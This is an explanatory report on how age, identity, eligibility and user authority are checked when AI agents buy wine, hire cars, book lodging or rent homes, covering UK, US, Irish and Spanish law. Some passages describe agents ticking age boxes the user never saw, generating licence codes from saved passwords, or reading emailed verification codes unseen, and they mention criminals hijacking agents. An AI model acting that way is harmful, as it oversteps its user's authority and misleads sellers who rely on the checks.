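# How AI agents should verify age, identity and eligibility before regulated transactions

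## What must be checked when an AI agent buys for someone

Some transactions are lawful only when a certain fact is true of the customer. A buyer of wine has to be old enough, a driver who rents a car needs a licence, and a bank has to know whose account it is opening. The business that needs the fact and acts on it, such as a shop, landlord or payment firm, is called the relying party. At a counter, the seller looks at the customer and asks for ID. Online, sellers ask customers to tick a box, type a date of birth, upload a document or face a camera, and some leave the check to whoever delivers the goods. Governments have recently demanded more such checks, for social media in Australia and for pornography in the UK, and research has followed. *Reconceptualizing Age Assurance as a Sociotechnical Problem* (Ma, Dumaru and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 85 publications on children's age checks,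 53 of which appeared in 2024 or 2025.

An AI agent is software that orders, books or pays for a person, the user. Agents that complete purchases are still new. In November 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, launched a way for its agents to pay at online shops, available at first only to Pro subscribers in the United States (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026), a study of when shopping agents may buy without asking, reports that few people have used agents to check out so far. When an agent buys, the seller still needs the same fact about the customer, but the customer may never see the page where the seller asks for it.

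### Two bottles of wine for Friday

A user tells an agent to order two bottles of wine. The platform, the company that runs the agent and connects it to sellers, usually already has a lot of information about the user. Google's Spark agent, for example, draws on connected apps, past chats, location and the websites where the user has signed in, according to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*. The account probably includes a date of birth that the user typed at sign-up. This date is a claim, which is a statement about the user that nobody has verified.

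The agent compares a few wine shops, chooses one and fills a basket. The shop is the relying party, because the seller is legally responsible if the wine goes to a child. The order includes a name, a delivery address and a payment, but not the customer's age.

Payment involves the card network and the user's bank. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a checkout in which the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a face or fingerprint check. The card network issues a payment token, a stand-in for the card with its own number, security code and expiry date, so that neither the shop nor the agent sees the real card. The bank identified the user when it opened the account and has a date of birth on file, but the token doesn't pass any of that information to the shop.

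The delivery driver arrives with a name, an address and perhaps an instruction to check ID. The driver is the first party in the chain to see anyone in person, and that person may be the user, a flatmate or the user's fifteen-year-old child.

No single party along this route has all the information. Ma and colleagues describe the same division in age checks generally. They split each check into the evidence, the component that evaluates it, the resulting statement about age, and the decision someone makes based on that statement. When a website admits a person after a document check, the person supplies the document, a verification firm validates it, and the website decides. Ma and colleagues also point out that a government ID and a self-reported birth date can yield the same result, such as "over 18". A wine shop that receives only "over 18" from an agent cannot tell which kind of evidence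 was used.

### Four questions in one order

The wine order raises four questions, and ordinary talk of "verifying the customer" runs them together:

- Is the buyer old enough? The answer is an attribute, a single fact about a person.
- Who is the buyer? The answer is an identity, the set of facts that singles out one person, such as name, date of birth and address.
- May this sale go ahead? The answer concerns eligibility, which means that the transaction meets its legal and contractual conditions.
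- Did the user authorise it? The answer concerns authority, the user's permission for the agent to make this purchase.

At a shop counter, the seller can make all of these checks at once, because the customer is there holding the bottle, hands over a card with a photograph and a date of birth, and pays. When an agent buys for someone, the seller can complete any one of the checks without completing the others.

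Suppose the user's phone sends the shop only a cryptographic proof that its owner is over 18. The shop still does not know the user's name, whether it may deliver wine to the delivery address, or whether the user asked the agent to buy the wine or only to list prices.

A shop could match the name and address on an order against a delivery firm's records and know exactly which person lives there, but it still wouldn't know that person's age or whether they sent the agent. A full identity with a date of birth would establish the age, which is why sellers ask for ID documents and end up holding far more information than the age. In *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them*, Kahn (2026) reports on a panel where Norman Menz, head of the security company Flare, expected criminals to hijack people's agents and to run their own agents on stolen identities. In either case, the shop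 would see a valid name.

Eligibility can sometimes be settled before anyone checks who the buyer is. Brannon (2026) notes in a trade article, *How to prepare for and safeguard AI-driven online alcohol sales*, that the rules depend on the seller's licence, the buyer's location and the method of pickup or delivery. If a shop's licence does not let it ship wine to the state in the delivery address, the sale is not allowed, whoever the buyer is. Approving a wine sale also requires checking the buyer's age, whereas the shop can sell grape juice without knowing it.

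A fingerprint on a phone can show only that the user authorised a purchase. It can record approval of two bottles at a stated price, but not whether the user is seventeen or an adult. Constantin reports that OpenAI restricts ChatGPT Wallet to people aged 18 and over, but a shop that relied on this would be accepting the platform's claim about the user's age without checking it. Authority must also come from the user's instructions, not their tastes. An agent that has learned that the user drinks Rioja every Friday can sensibly suggest a bottle, but it still needs an instruction to buy one. *Preference Is Not Permission* points out that an agent that always buys will sometimes exceed its authority, while one that always asks leaves the user to supervise it.

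How many of the four questions a seller needs answered depends on the transaction. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) says a seller will need information about the identity of the person behind an agent, or of someone who guarantees payment, just as with a human buyer. That is right for a bank account but goes too far for wine, at least as a general rule, because a customer who pays cash over the counter can show an ID for the birth date and leave without the seller recording a name. Brannon's list for alcohol sellers is closer to what they need. He asks for proof that the human can legally buy and proof that the agent followed that human's instructions.

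### Why software at the checkout changes the problem

Most online checks assume that a person is at the screen. For example, many shops use a pop-up that asks visitors to confirm that they are 18 or 21. Brannon observes that this pop-up, even when a person answers it, records a claim and leaves verification to checkout, pickup or delivery. An agent working through the shop's web pages can click the box itself, so the shop may record a confirmation of age from a page the user never saw. If the agent orders through an interface meant for programs, the pop-up does not load at all. Brannon therefore advises sellers to put the control into the order system on the server, which every order has to pass through. A camera check needs the user's face, so the agent has to stop and bring in the user.

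The platform's position between user and seller matters as much. A shop that deals directly with a customer's device can, for instance, see roughly where the connection comes from. Google tells merchants who join its checkout that they cannot restrict its requests by country, because it sends the requests from its own servers and cannot guarantee where those are. The requests are labelled as Google's, and the merchant can verify that they come from Google, but the merchant's information about the user comes from the address and other customer details in the order. Google also keeps a record of the order until the user asks for its deletion, so a second company knows what the user bought.

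Under both OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* and Google's arrangement, the shop remains the merchant of record, the business that makes the sale and is responsible for it. It is still the relying party, but it has less information about the customer.

An agent may also work inside an account that the user already has with the shop. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on who may let agents into online accounts, calls such an agent an account-level proxy, meaning that it reads, fills in forms and carries out tasks as the user could, and its authority comes entirely from the user. Suppose the wine shop checked the user's ID last year and stored the result. An agent that signs in today benefits from that check. The age on file is still correct, but the shop can't tell from the stored result whether the person whose ID it saw has anything to do with today's order.

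### What the platforms exclude

Large platforms have mostly kept wine out of their own checkouts. OpenAI's *Commerce policies*, updated on 29 September 2026, prohibit alcoholic drinks above 0.5% alcohol by volume, along with tobacco, nicotine products and the accessories for using them. They also prohibit gambling, prescription medicines, firearms, pepper spray, and certain knives where the law restricts them.

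Google has a similar rule. Brannon reported that Google's direct checkout excludes products that require an ID check, and Google's instructions to merchants confirm this. *Prepare your Merchant Center account* lists age-restricted items that need ID verification, such as alcohol and tobacco, as ineligible for checkout, along with equipment rental and leasing. Each product in a merchant's catalogue has a yes/no flag for checkout that defaults to "no", and merchants must leave it at "no" for wine.

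An exclusion of this kind is convenient because it checks the product rather than the buyer. The platform does not need a date of birth, the agent does not handle passport images, and the shop does not receive orders it has no way to check. The rule is crude, since it refuses a fifty-year-old as well as a child. It also relies on merchants labelling their products correctly. If a merchant flags a gift hamper as eligible and overlooks the alcohol inside, the exclusion will not stop the sale.

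### What the exclusions leave open

These rules apply only to shopping on the platform itself. OpenAI's standards cover product listings and merchants within its shopping experiences, so they do not cover a wine shop that has never listed there. Google's list of ineligible products covers purchases on Google's own surfaces, such as the Gemini app. Google also has a separate agent that it says buys directly on the merchant's website. That agent works with select US merchants, pays with the user's saved card, and is designed to go ahead only if the final price is no higher than the one the user confirmed. The price condition is a sensible check on the agent's authority to buy, but it does not establish the user's age.

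The agent in Google's Chrome browser can work on a much wider range of websites. It chooses them itself and can access those where the user has signed in. If the user asks for wine, the agent can open an ordinary wine shop that has no arrangement with Google. Google says the agent may ask the user to take over to finalise a payment, accept terms of service or create an account. The agent is also meant to ask for confirmation before it submits a web form, which might or might not cover ticking a box marked "I am over 18". Google mentions safeguards against harmful requests but names no goods that the agent must refuse to buy. It tells users that they are responsible for what the agent does, including unexpected purchases. Responsibility among the companies involved is less settled. At the panel Kahn covered, Courtney Robinson of the finance platform Akoya said that firms are negotiating liability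 one contract at a time.

A rule about the agent's own conduct would apply on any website. OpenAI wrote such a rule for an earlier product. Its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that the agent "should not transact for regulated goods or gamble" and that OpenAI trained the model to refuse. In testing, the agent refused 97.0% of disallowed financial tasks such as gambling, but OpenAI gave no separate figure for regulated goods. The agent asked for confirmation before completing a financial transaction in 100.0% of tests, so the check on the user's authority was more reliable than the check on eligibility. OpenAI's usage rules of the same date, *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies*, required users to be at least 18 and to follow the applicable law in regulated activities. Such a rule covers more purchases than a catalogue ban but is less reliable, because the model has to recognise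 restricted items on unfamiliar pages.

Some sellers block AI agents. Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026) reports that some retail sites accept them while others, including Amazon, do not. Constantin also cites United Airlines, which said in November 2026 that it would block agents from booking tickets. A seller that blocks agents does not have to answer any of the four questions, but it must be able to tell an agent from a customer, which is hard when the agent uses the customer's own browser and account.

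OpenAI has been moving towards the open web, where catalogue bans matter least. A member of Kahn's panel said that by June 2026 the company had turned away from Instant Checkout, its feature for buying inside the chat. Five months later it introduced ChatGPT Wallet, which agents use to pay on shops' own websites. Unless the platform also restricts the agent itself, it is up to the shop's order system and the delivery driver to stop a fifteen-year-old from getting the wine there.

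## Who must be old enough when alcohol is sold online

If a fifteen-year-old accepts a wine delivery, whether anyone has broken the law depends on the exact terms of the age rule. "Over-18s only" is shorthand for a rule with five parts: whose age counts, what the threshold is, who must check it, when they must check it, and what evidence is sufficient. Two places can share a threshold and differ on the other four parts. An agent that knows only the threshold may correctly report the wrong person's age to the seller, or report the right person's age too late.

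### A sale that happens in a warehouse

The Licensing Act 2003 governs alcohol sales in England and Wales. The buyer must be at least 18, and section 146 makes it an offence to sell alcohol to anyone younger, as the solicitor Robert Botkai explains in Forecourt Trader (2026).

Business Companion's *Alcohol*, a guide from the Chartered Trading Standards Institute, sets out a defence for a seller who faces this charge. The seller must have believed that the buyer was 18 or over. The seller must also have taken all reasonable steps to find out the buyer's age, unless nobody could reasonably have suspected from the buyer's appearance that they were under 18. Taking reasonable steps means asking for evidence that would convince a reasonable person. A business charged because of someone else's conduct, such as an employee's, can argue that it exercised all due diligence to avoid the offence.

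An online seller never sees the buyer, so the part of the defence about appearance is little help and the seller has to rely on evidence. Business Companion's *Online sales of age-restricted products* lists checks that are unlikely to be enough: a tick box, a typed date of birth, a disclaimer that treats every customer as an adult, a button accepting the terms and conditions, or taking only credit cards. Under-18s cannot get credit cards, but they can get some debit and prepaid cards, and a shop's payment system probably can't distinguish these from credit cards. An agent that ticks the box or copies a date of birth from the user's account gives the seller the same weak evidence.

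When the age check must happen depends on an unusual rule about where a sale takes place. Under section 190, a sale happens where the seller sets aside particular bottles for the order, which lawyers call appropriating them to the contract. The Home Office's consultation paper *Alcohol licensing* (2024) quotes the official example of a telephone order, in which the warehouse that holds the stock needs a licence but the call centre does not. The paper puts the required age check at the point of sale or appropriation, not at delivery. On that reading, an agent could place an order before the user had proved their age, provided that the user did so before the warehouse picked the bottles.

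The warehouse rule also puts a large online seller at greater risk of committing a further offence. A licence holder commits this offence by unlawfully selling alcohol to under-18s at the same premises on two or more occasions within three consecutive months. A national warehouse is one set of premises, so two unlawful sales to buyers at opposite ends of the country would count together. If the seller's order system accepts an agent's tick in a box as proof of age, a second unlawful sale may soon follow the first. The police or trading standards can then close the premises to alcohol sales for 48 to 336 hours instead of prosecuting, and a court that convicts can suspend the licence for up to three months.

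### What the law asks of the driver

Section 151 of the Act makes it an offence for a person who works on licensed premises to knowingly deliver alcohol sold there to someone under 18. The offence doesn't cover deliveries to the buyer's home or workplace, so a driver doesn't commit it by handing the wine to the user's fifteen-year-old child at the user's own home.

The rules for selling knives remotely are stricter. To rely on the due diligence defence, a retailer who sells a bladed article remotely must mark the package for delivery to an adult only, take all reasonable precautions to ensure that someone aged 18 or over receives it, and not have it delivered to a locker. The delivery company has a separate duty to hand it to an adult. The law is stricter still for air weapons, which the dealer must hand over face to face. The Home Office asked in its consultation whether the knife rules,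 or similar ones, should apply to alcohol.

In practice, many drivers ask for ID when they deliver alcohol because sellers and trade guidance tell them to. Business Companion recommends this doorstep check but warns that outside couriers may not accept responsibility for it. RASG's *Rapid Delivery Services Delivering Age Restricted Products* (2023), an alcohol retailers' group's guidance for firms that deliver quickly, concentrates on the doorstep but notes that an online check before delivery can also prevent underage sales. Business Companion also tells retailers not to send age-restricted goods to self-service lockers, because this would affect their due diligence defence, so an agent arranging a delivery should not choose a locker for wine even if the shop's website offers one.

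### Buying for someone under 18

An adult who buys alcohol for someone under 18 commits an offence known as proxy purchasing. As a limited exception, an accompanying adult may buy beer, wine or cider for a 16- or 17-year-old to drink with a substantial meal in a restaurant. Business Companion says licence holders also have a duty to prevent proxy sales. It advises staff to watch for teenagers approaching an adult outside the shop, or for a customer who insists too much that the drink is for their own use.

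None of these signs reaches an online seller, but the agent may have much better evidence. A user who writes "order some cider for my daughter's sixteenth birthday party" has given the agent reason to think sixteen-year-olds may drink it, while the shop will see only an adult's name and a basket of cider. The cider might be for the parents, so a sensible agent would ask who is going to drink it and refuse to place the order if the answer is the sixteen-year-olds. The agent can do this without sending the shop a copy of the conversation, and proof of the user's age would not have revealed the problem.

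### Who pays when the technology is wrong

The Home Office ran its consultation from January to March 2024 and received 251 complete responses from licensing authorities, police, the drinks trade, technology companies, charities and members of the public. It published the answers in *Alcohol licensing: age verification consultation results* (2024). The respondents chose to take part and many had a commercial interest, so the percentages reflect the views of interested parties rather than the public as a whole.

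Most respondents (72%) wanted the law to let customers prove their age with a certified digital identity. They were more divided on whether the Act adequately covers age checks when a sale isn't face to face, with 49% saying no, 31% saying yes and 21% neither agreeing nor disagreeing. Among those who wanted change, 92% wanted it for every delivery model. Objectors worried that further checks would affect some of those models, such as leaving a parcel in a safe place for the customer to collect. The concern is reasonable, since an adult who is out at work would have to rearrange the delivery. The government decided that the subject needed more work and left the Act's rules on remote sales unchanged.

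The consultation also asked who should be responsible if the technology fails and a child gets alcohol. No answer won a majority:

- 36% wanted the Act to place additional responsibility on the provider of faulty or inaccurate technology.
- 26% wanted no change, so that the licence holder commits the offence and recovers any loss from the provider under their contract.
- 22% wanted the Act to make licence holders responsible for ensuring that the technology is accurate and works.
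- 16% chose "other", and some of these wanted both the provider and the licence holder to carry more responsibility.

In its consultation paper, the government had already favoured leaving the matter to contracts. This works tolerably well when a shop buys an age-check service, because the two companies can agree in their contract who pays for mistakes. It works badly when an agent uses a shop's public website without prior arrangement. If the agent's platform has the wrong age on record for the user, the shop still faces the criminal charge and may have no contract under which to recover its loss from the platform. The shop therefore has good reason to ignore what the agent says about age and run its own check.

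### Digital proof of age since September 2026

Until September 2026, the licence conditions required proof of age to have a photograph, a date of birth and either a hologram or an ultraviolet mark. Phones cannot show an ultraviolet mark, so customers had to use physical documents. The UK Parliament's *Licensing Act 2003 (Mandatory Licensing Conditions) (Amendment) Order 2026 Work package* (2026) records that ministers laid a draft order to change this on 30 June 2026, both Houses approved it on 8 September, and it came into force on 15 September.

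The order lets a licence holder accept a digital proof of age through a provider on the government's register. *Enabling the use of digital verification services for alcohol age checks* (Office for Digital Identities and Attributes, 2026) summarises the terms. The seller must be covered by an agreement with the provider. The provider must have verified the customer's identity to a "medium" level of confidence, and must be able to confirm that the customer meets the age threshold and that the information relates to the person presenting it. Sellers don't have to accept digital proof, and customers don't have to use it.

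OfDIA's *How digital verification services can be used to support alcohol purchases* (2026) states that staff may not judge a digital proof by looking at it, since convincing fakes are easy to make. The check has to run through the registered service, so a shop cannot use a screenshot of a digital ID sent by a customer's agent. Sellers also may not use age estimation, in which software guesses a person's age from their face, even as a trial. Business Companion's guide to online sales, last updated in February 2026, lists facial age estimation among the available tools, but it covers age-restricted goods in general. For alcohol, an online seller should follow OfDIA's stricter guidance.

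Some premises can't use the new option yet. According to *Digital age verification now in force* (2026), a briefing by the law firm TLT, the order does not change the individual conditions in a shop's licence. If a condition says that "the only forms of acceptable ID are" a list of physical documents, the shop has to get the licence varied first.

The order also covers online sales, though this is not obvious. It amends a condition that requires sellers to have an age verification policy. An *Explanatory Note* to an earlier version of the conditions states that this one applies even to licences that only permit sales for drinking off the premises, and TLT also describes it as covering both on-premises and off-premises sales. An online wine shop's warehouse needs a licence, so the condition applies there and the shop can accept digital proof of age. In its response to the consultation, the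 government had also promised to allow digital identity wherever a customer might have to show a physical document.

But the condition requires ID from customers who *appear* to be under 18, or under a higher age set by the seller, and nobody at the warehouse sees the customer. The order adds a new kind of evidence but does not change when ID is required. It does not require online sellers to ask for digital proof or move the check to the doorstep. The official explanations also focus on shops and bars. The Office for Digital Identities and Attributes refers to the customer "in front of" the licence holder. *Digital Proof of Age for Alcohol*, a briefing from the Association of Convenience Stores, describes only two uses, by staff with a scanning device and at a self-checkout. It predicted that most retailers would not have this technology when the rules changed.

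The best reading of the order is that an online seller may use a registered service, and would strengthen its defence by doing so, but does not have to. A wine shop that chose to use one could pause an agent's order, send the user to the service, and release the bottles for picking only when the service confirms that the user is over 18.

Alcohol delivery may get its own rules. *Digital proof of age for alcohol sales moves a step closer* (2026), by the licensing solicitors Poppleston Allen, covers only the order, but the firm also reports that the Home Office and the health department are examining how the licensing rules apply to online sales and deliveries. A ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Alcoholic Drinks* confirms that the Home Office is consulting experts about home delivery.

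### Texas, Louisiana and Ireland

In the United States the minimum age is 21, and each state sets the other parts of the rule. In Texas, section 109.61 of the Alcoholic Beverage Code lets a seller scan the machine-readable part of a driving licence to check age, and restricts what the seller may do with the data afterwards. A seller who relied in good faith on a scanner that identified the licence as valid has a defence. This defence suits shop sales, where the customer hands over the card, but is much less useful to a seller who receives a date of birth from an agent, because there is no card to scan.

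Louisiana's law on alcohol deliveries requires the delivery person to check at the door that the recipient is at least 21, even when someone else placed the order and paid.

Sellers who ship across the country face many combinations of these rules. Beverage Law's *Alcohol Marketplaces 2.0 Part 4*, an undated post on a law blog, reports that many states require formal verification of the purchaser, either from a copy of a government ID or through an online service, and that a few require the purchaser's or recipient's date of birth on shipping reports. The post also advises using the carriers' adult-signature service for every direct shipment. It finds fewer explicit requirements for apps that pass local orders to a shop or restaurant. An agent that enters one date of birth for an American order may have covered only the purchaser or only the recipient, when both ages matter.

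Ireland, like England, sets the minimum age at 18, but its law also covers delivery. Section 31 of the Intoxicating Liquor Act 1988 forbids a licence holder to sell or deliver alcohol to anyone under 18, while English law largely exempts delivery to the buyer's home. In Oireachtas' *Dáil Éireann Debate. Question 741 & 742* (2025), the Irish politician Pearse Doherty asked the justice minister whether the framework was adequate to prevent sales to minors through delivery apps. In Oireachtas' *Dáil Éireann debate. Question 634* (2026), James Geoghegan raised the use of apps to sell alcohol outside the hours that the seller's licence allows, which is unlawful whatever the buyer's age.

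### Why website age checks are a different matter

Many of the new age-check laws concern what people may see online, so they may be a poor model for wine sales. The best-known American case is *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, in which the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law by six votes to three in June 2025. The law requires commercial websites to verify that visitors are at least 18 if more than a third of their material is sexual and harmful to minors.

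The justices disagreed about how strictly to review the burden that an age check places on adults, who have a constitutional right to see much of this material. Justice Clarence Thomas, for the majority, held that the burden was incidental and applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than it needs to. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, wanted strict scrutiny, under which Texas would have had to show that no less restrictive measure would protect children equally well. Buying a bottle of wine isn't speech, so a law on wine sales doesn't raise this problem. The majority cited alcohol as a familiar example of a product for which states already require proof of age.

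*Paxton* therefore settles very little for a wine shop. It allows a state to require age checks on certain websites, but it does not establish that the same check satisfies the liquor laws. The five parts also differ between websites and wine sales. A website must check the visitor's age when the visitor asks for access, and no driver can correct a mistake later. A wine seller can accept an order, check the buyer's age before dispatch and have the driver check the recipient's age at delivery.

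Different authorities may enforce the age rules for online services and for alcohol sales. Lewis Silkin's *Age assurance in 2026* (2026), a law firm's guide, reports that the UK's data protection regulator fined Reddit £14.47 million for failing to introduce age checks and for unlawfully processing children's personal information. Reddit's policy barred under-13s, but the company had no age verification measures until July 2025, and then relied on users' own statements. For an underage alcohol sale in England, the police may give the person at the till a £90 penalty notice, and the business may lose its licence. A typed date of birth is weak evidence under both regimes, but an agent that satisfies one can't assume it has satisfied the other.

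### What happens when minors try to order

The most useful evidence on whether these checks work comes from test purchases, in which young people try to buy alcohol and researchers record what happens. *Internet Alcohol Sales to Minors*, by Rebecca Williams and Kurt Ribisl (2012), reports a US test in which eight people aged 18 to 20, all below the legal drinking age, placed orders with 100 popular online sellers.

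Of the 100 orders, 45 arrived, age checks stopped 28, and 27 failed for other reasons. At the checkout, 59% of sellers used weak age verification or none. Drivers checked age inconsistently, and when they tried, the check failed about half the time. These results give sellers little reason to skip the online check and rely on the driver to ask for ID.

The study predates most of today's delivery apps and all shopping agents, so its 45% should not be quoted as a current rate. Its testers would also have been adults in most other countries. Governments have been short of newer figures too. The Home Office asked in its 2024 consultation for evidence of how often alcohol reaches minors at delivery or through someone ordering for them. It also said that a lack of quantitative data prevented it from estimating the costs and benefits of its proposals. In November 2025, Doherty asked the Irish minister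 for non-compliance rates in home delivery.

A test with agents would need to separate two failures that Williams and Ribisl's testers could not produce. An agent might get past a checkout that would have stopped a teenager, for instance because a parent's verified account is open in the browser. Or it might do no better than a teenager at any one checkout, but try twenty shops in the time a person takes to try one. The second failure matters a great deal if even a few of those shops accept a tick box as proof of age.

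### A gift, a teenager and a monthly case

Suppose a forty-year-old in Leeds asks an agent to send whisky to a thirty-year-old friend in Bristol. In English law, the user's age counts for the sale, and a proof from the user's phone could establish it. The friend's age matters only on delivery. The exemption for home deliveries covers places where the buyer lives or works, so it doesn't cover the friend's home. If the shop's own driver knowingly hands the bottle to the friend's fifteen-year-old son there, the driver may commit an offence, whereas the same handover at the user's house would be exempt. In Louisiana, the friend would have to be at least 21 and at home to receive the whisky. The agent can't prove the friend's age with the user's credentials, but it can ask the user whether the friend is an adult and when someone will be in.

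A fifteen-year-old might use a parent's tablet to tell the parent's agent to order vodka. Even if the shop verified the parent's ID a year earlier, the teenager is in substance the buyer. The shop may still have a defence if it believed the parent was ordering and its evidence would convince a reasonable person. Business Companion notes that sellers may need to check age only when a customer sets up an account or first buys. That practice is reasonable when the account holder does the shopping, but weaker when anyone with access to the tablet can start an order by speaking to it. Requiring the parent's fingerprint to approve the purchase would stop this teenager, but not a parent who knows the vodka is for the teenager and approves it anyway. The sale would then pass every age check, even though the parent had committed the offence of buying for a minor.

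In the last example, a user has told an agent to order a case of wine every month. The shop checked the user's age in January, and in June the user's seventeen-year-old daughter answers the door to the delivery. The warehouse sets aside new bottles each month, so each order is probably a separate sale under section 190, though the January age check still holds for the user. English law allows the driver to hand the wine to the daughter because the delivery is to the buyer's home. A driver who follows the trade guidance will still refuse, and so will a driver in Louisiana, where the law requires it. The agent could avoid the wasted trip by booking the delivery for an evening when the user is home.

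## What makes a person eligible to rent a car or a home

The minimum age for hiring a car depends on the company, unlike the minimum age for buying alcohol, which is the same in every English shop. A person can drive a car in Britain at 17, but many hire firms refuse drivers under 21 or 23 and charge those under 25 an extra daily fee. One firm may refuse a 20-year-old with a full licence while another accepts them. An agent that treats every such condition as law will give up on bookings that are possible or ask its user for unnecessary documents.

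A useful test for telling legal conditions from contractual ones is whether the firm could waive them. A car hire firm can waive its minimum age, which is a term of its contract, but not the requirement for a driving licence, because in Britain it is an offence to permit someone to drive without a licence. Only a legal condition can make a check compulsory. A contractual condition gives the firm a reason to check, but the firm chooses how strictly, and the customer can go elsewhere.

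British law requires every driver to be insured, and a hire car's insurance policy determines which drivers it covers. If two friends share the driving and the hire agreement names only one of them, the other may be driving uninsured, which is an offence even with a valid licence. Firms often charge for an additional driver, so an agent looking for the lowest price may leave the second driver out. The agent should ask who will drive before it compares prices.

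To quote a price, a car rental firm that charges a fee for drivers under 25 needs to know only whether each driver is at least 25. Staff can check the exact date of birth on the licence at pick-up.

### The driving licence check code

A British photocard licence shows who the driver is but not whether a court banned them last month. Drivers used to carry a paper counterpart that listed penalty points. The government abolished it on 8 June 2015, having replaced around 445,000 lost counterparts in a year at a cost to drivers of £20 each, according to the official leaflet *Hiring a vehicle*. Drivers now share their record with a code:

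1. The driver signs in to a government website and opens their licence record.
2. The driver generates a check code.
3. The driver gives the hire firm the code and the last eight characters of the licence number.
4. The firm enters both on a government website and sees which vehicles the person may drive, along with any penalty points or disqualifications.
5. The code expires after one use or after 21 days, whichever comes first.

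The driver can also cancel the code at any time, as DVLA's *Share driving licence changes to the check code* (2015) explains. The firm gets its answer from DVLA, which issues the licences, so it doesn't have to trust a scan. The driver controls who sees the record and for how long, but not which parts of it they see. A firm that only wants to know whether the licence is valid also learns about an old speeding conviction, which a system with selective disclosure could withhold.

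DVLA extended the code's life from 72 hours to 21 days after users complained, particularly those who needed it while travelling. Even 21 days is too short for an agent that books in March for August, so it should set a reminder to get the code shortly before the trip. *Driving licence check code extended from 72 hours to 21 days* (2015) confirms that a third party can redeem each code only once. If an agent sent the same code to five firms while comparing prices, only the first to redeem it could use it. The leaflet also notes that only some firms ask for a code, so the agent should check whether the chosen firm needs one.

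A code does not prove that the driver created it. BVRLA's *New service check code for driving licence on GOV.UK* (2024), a notice from the vehicle rental trade body, describes a newer way to get a code, through an account that drivers open with an email address and password, without verifying their identity again. An agent with access to the user's saved passwords might be able to generate a code there without asking. The code also does not show that the person collecting the car is the driver on the record, so staff still have to compare the customer's face with the photocard.

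### Guest registration in Spain

The law may require a hotel to identify its guests even if it sets no conditions on who can stay. Spain's *Real Decreto 933/2021* (BOE, 2021) imposes one of the most demanding versions of this duty. Its stated purpose is to help the police fight terrorism and organised crime. The decree applies to car hire, hotels, campsites and holiday flats, including private hosts who let a room only occasionally.

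The host must collect each guest's name, sex, nationality, date of birth, home address, contact details, and the type and number of an identity document. The host also records the payment, including the card number and expiry date. A car hire firm collects similar details about the renter, the main driver and any second driver, plus the drivers' licence details. Every guest over 14 must sign the registration form, while an accompanying adult supplies the details of younger children. Businesses keep the data for three years. They must report to the authorities within 24 hours of the booking and again within 24 hours of the start of the stay or hire.

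Hosts must make sure that the details match the guest's identity document, and many have taken this as a reason to ask for a copy. In June 2025 the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) told them not to. Its *Nota de la Agencia Española de Protección de Datos* explains that asking for a copy breaches the principle of data minimisation, because the copy contains more than the decree requires, such as the photograph and the names of the holder's parents. It also creates a risk of identity theft. A copy would not be enough anyway, because an identity card lacks some of the required details and an emailed image does not prove who sent it.

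The authority considers that a form with only the required fields could be enough. At a reception desk, staff can compare the form with the document the guest shows them. For online check-in, the authority suggests digital certificates, a comparison with the payment details, or a security code sent to the guest's phone or email. An agent weakens some of these methods. If it can read the user's inbox, it can enter the emailed code without the user knowing a check took place. Payment details can confirm only the person who pays, not the other guests.

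A complaint to the authority shows the risk of one person sending documents for a group. According to the complainant in AEPD's *PA/00046/2025*, a country house asked over WhatsApp for images of the identity documents of everyone who would stay. The complainant sent them, but the booking fell through, and the host did not answer a request to delete the images and then blocked further messages. Such requests apparently continue, since the consumer group FACUA was still warning in July 2026 that hotels are not allowed to demand a photo or scan.

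The decree may not survive in its present form. On 4 June 2026 the European Commission opened a case against Spain, which its *June infringements package* (2026) summarises. The Commission considers the data excessive, particularly the payment and GPS data, and three years' retention disproportionate. It also objects that police access is not limited to specific purposes. The case is at the first step of the procedure, a letter of formal notice, and no court has ruled on the decree. The hotel association CEHAT (2026), which called for immediate repeal, therefore went too far in saying that the case confirmed a breach of European law. Aquí Europa's *Interior paraliza la Orden Ministerial del registro de viajeros* (2026) reported on 29 June that Spain's interior ministry had responded by freezing a planned order with more detailed rules until the case ends, but that the decree remained in force.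 An agent should therefore expect Spanish hosts to keep asking for the full list.

The company that runs the agent may have duties of its own. The decree covers digital platforms that act as intermediaries for lodging or car hire in Spain, whether or not they charge. A service that takes bookings inside a chat looks much like such an intermediary. An agent that fills in a hotel's own web page for the user is harder to classify. The decree was written in 2021 and doesn't mention agents.

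### Right-to-rent checks in England

The law in England requires landlords to check that every adult tenant has a legal right to rent, which depends on nationality or immigration status. The Home Office's *Landlord's guide to right to rent checks* places the check before the tenancy agreement, so an AI agent can search for flats and arrange viewings without it, but the landlord can't safely sign until it is complete.

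The Home Office's 2023 *Draft code of practice on right to rent* says landlords should make reasonable enquiries about who will live in the property, including people the agreement doesn't name. Right to rent checks apply to a person's only or main home, so a week in a holiday flat doesn't normally require one.

Landlords can check a tenant's right to rent in three ways, according to Walmsley's *New rules on Right to Rent* (2026), written for a landlords' association: they can inspect physical documents, use the Home Office's online service, or use a private digital verification service. The online service suits tenants with an eVisa, a digital record of immigration status. The tenant generates a share code and gives it to the landlord, much as a driver does with a hire firm. The code must be for a right to rent check. If it has expired or comes from another service, the landlord must ask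 for a new one, according to the Home Office's *Right to rent checks*. An agent therefore can't use an old job application code that it finds in the user's email.

The rules for private services changed on 1 October 2026. Under *The Immigration (Restrictions on Employment and Residential Accommodation)* (2026), a digital identity check counts only if the provider is listed on the government's register as offering right-to-rent checks. The provider can use a British or Irish passport that is current or expired no more than six months ago, an Irish passport card, or a digital version of another listed document supplied by that document's issuer. A landlord who relies on facial recognition software to match a tenant to a document must also get the software from a registered provider.

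*Updating the supplementary codes for right to work and right to rent* (2026) explains that a landlord who uses an unregistered service loses the "statutory excuse" but doesn't automatically break the law. The excuse protects a landlord from a civil penalty if a tenant turns out to have no right to rent. Lumley (2026), in *New Right to Rent digital verification rules for landlords*, puts the penalty at up to £20,000 per occupier for repeat breaches. Walmsley also mentions prison sentences of up to five years for landlords who knew or had reasonable cause to believe that the tenant had no right to rent. Given these penalties, a landlord has no reason to accept an agent's statement that its user is British, or a passport image the platform has on file.

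### Tenants without a passport

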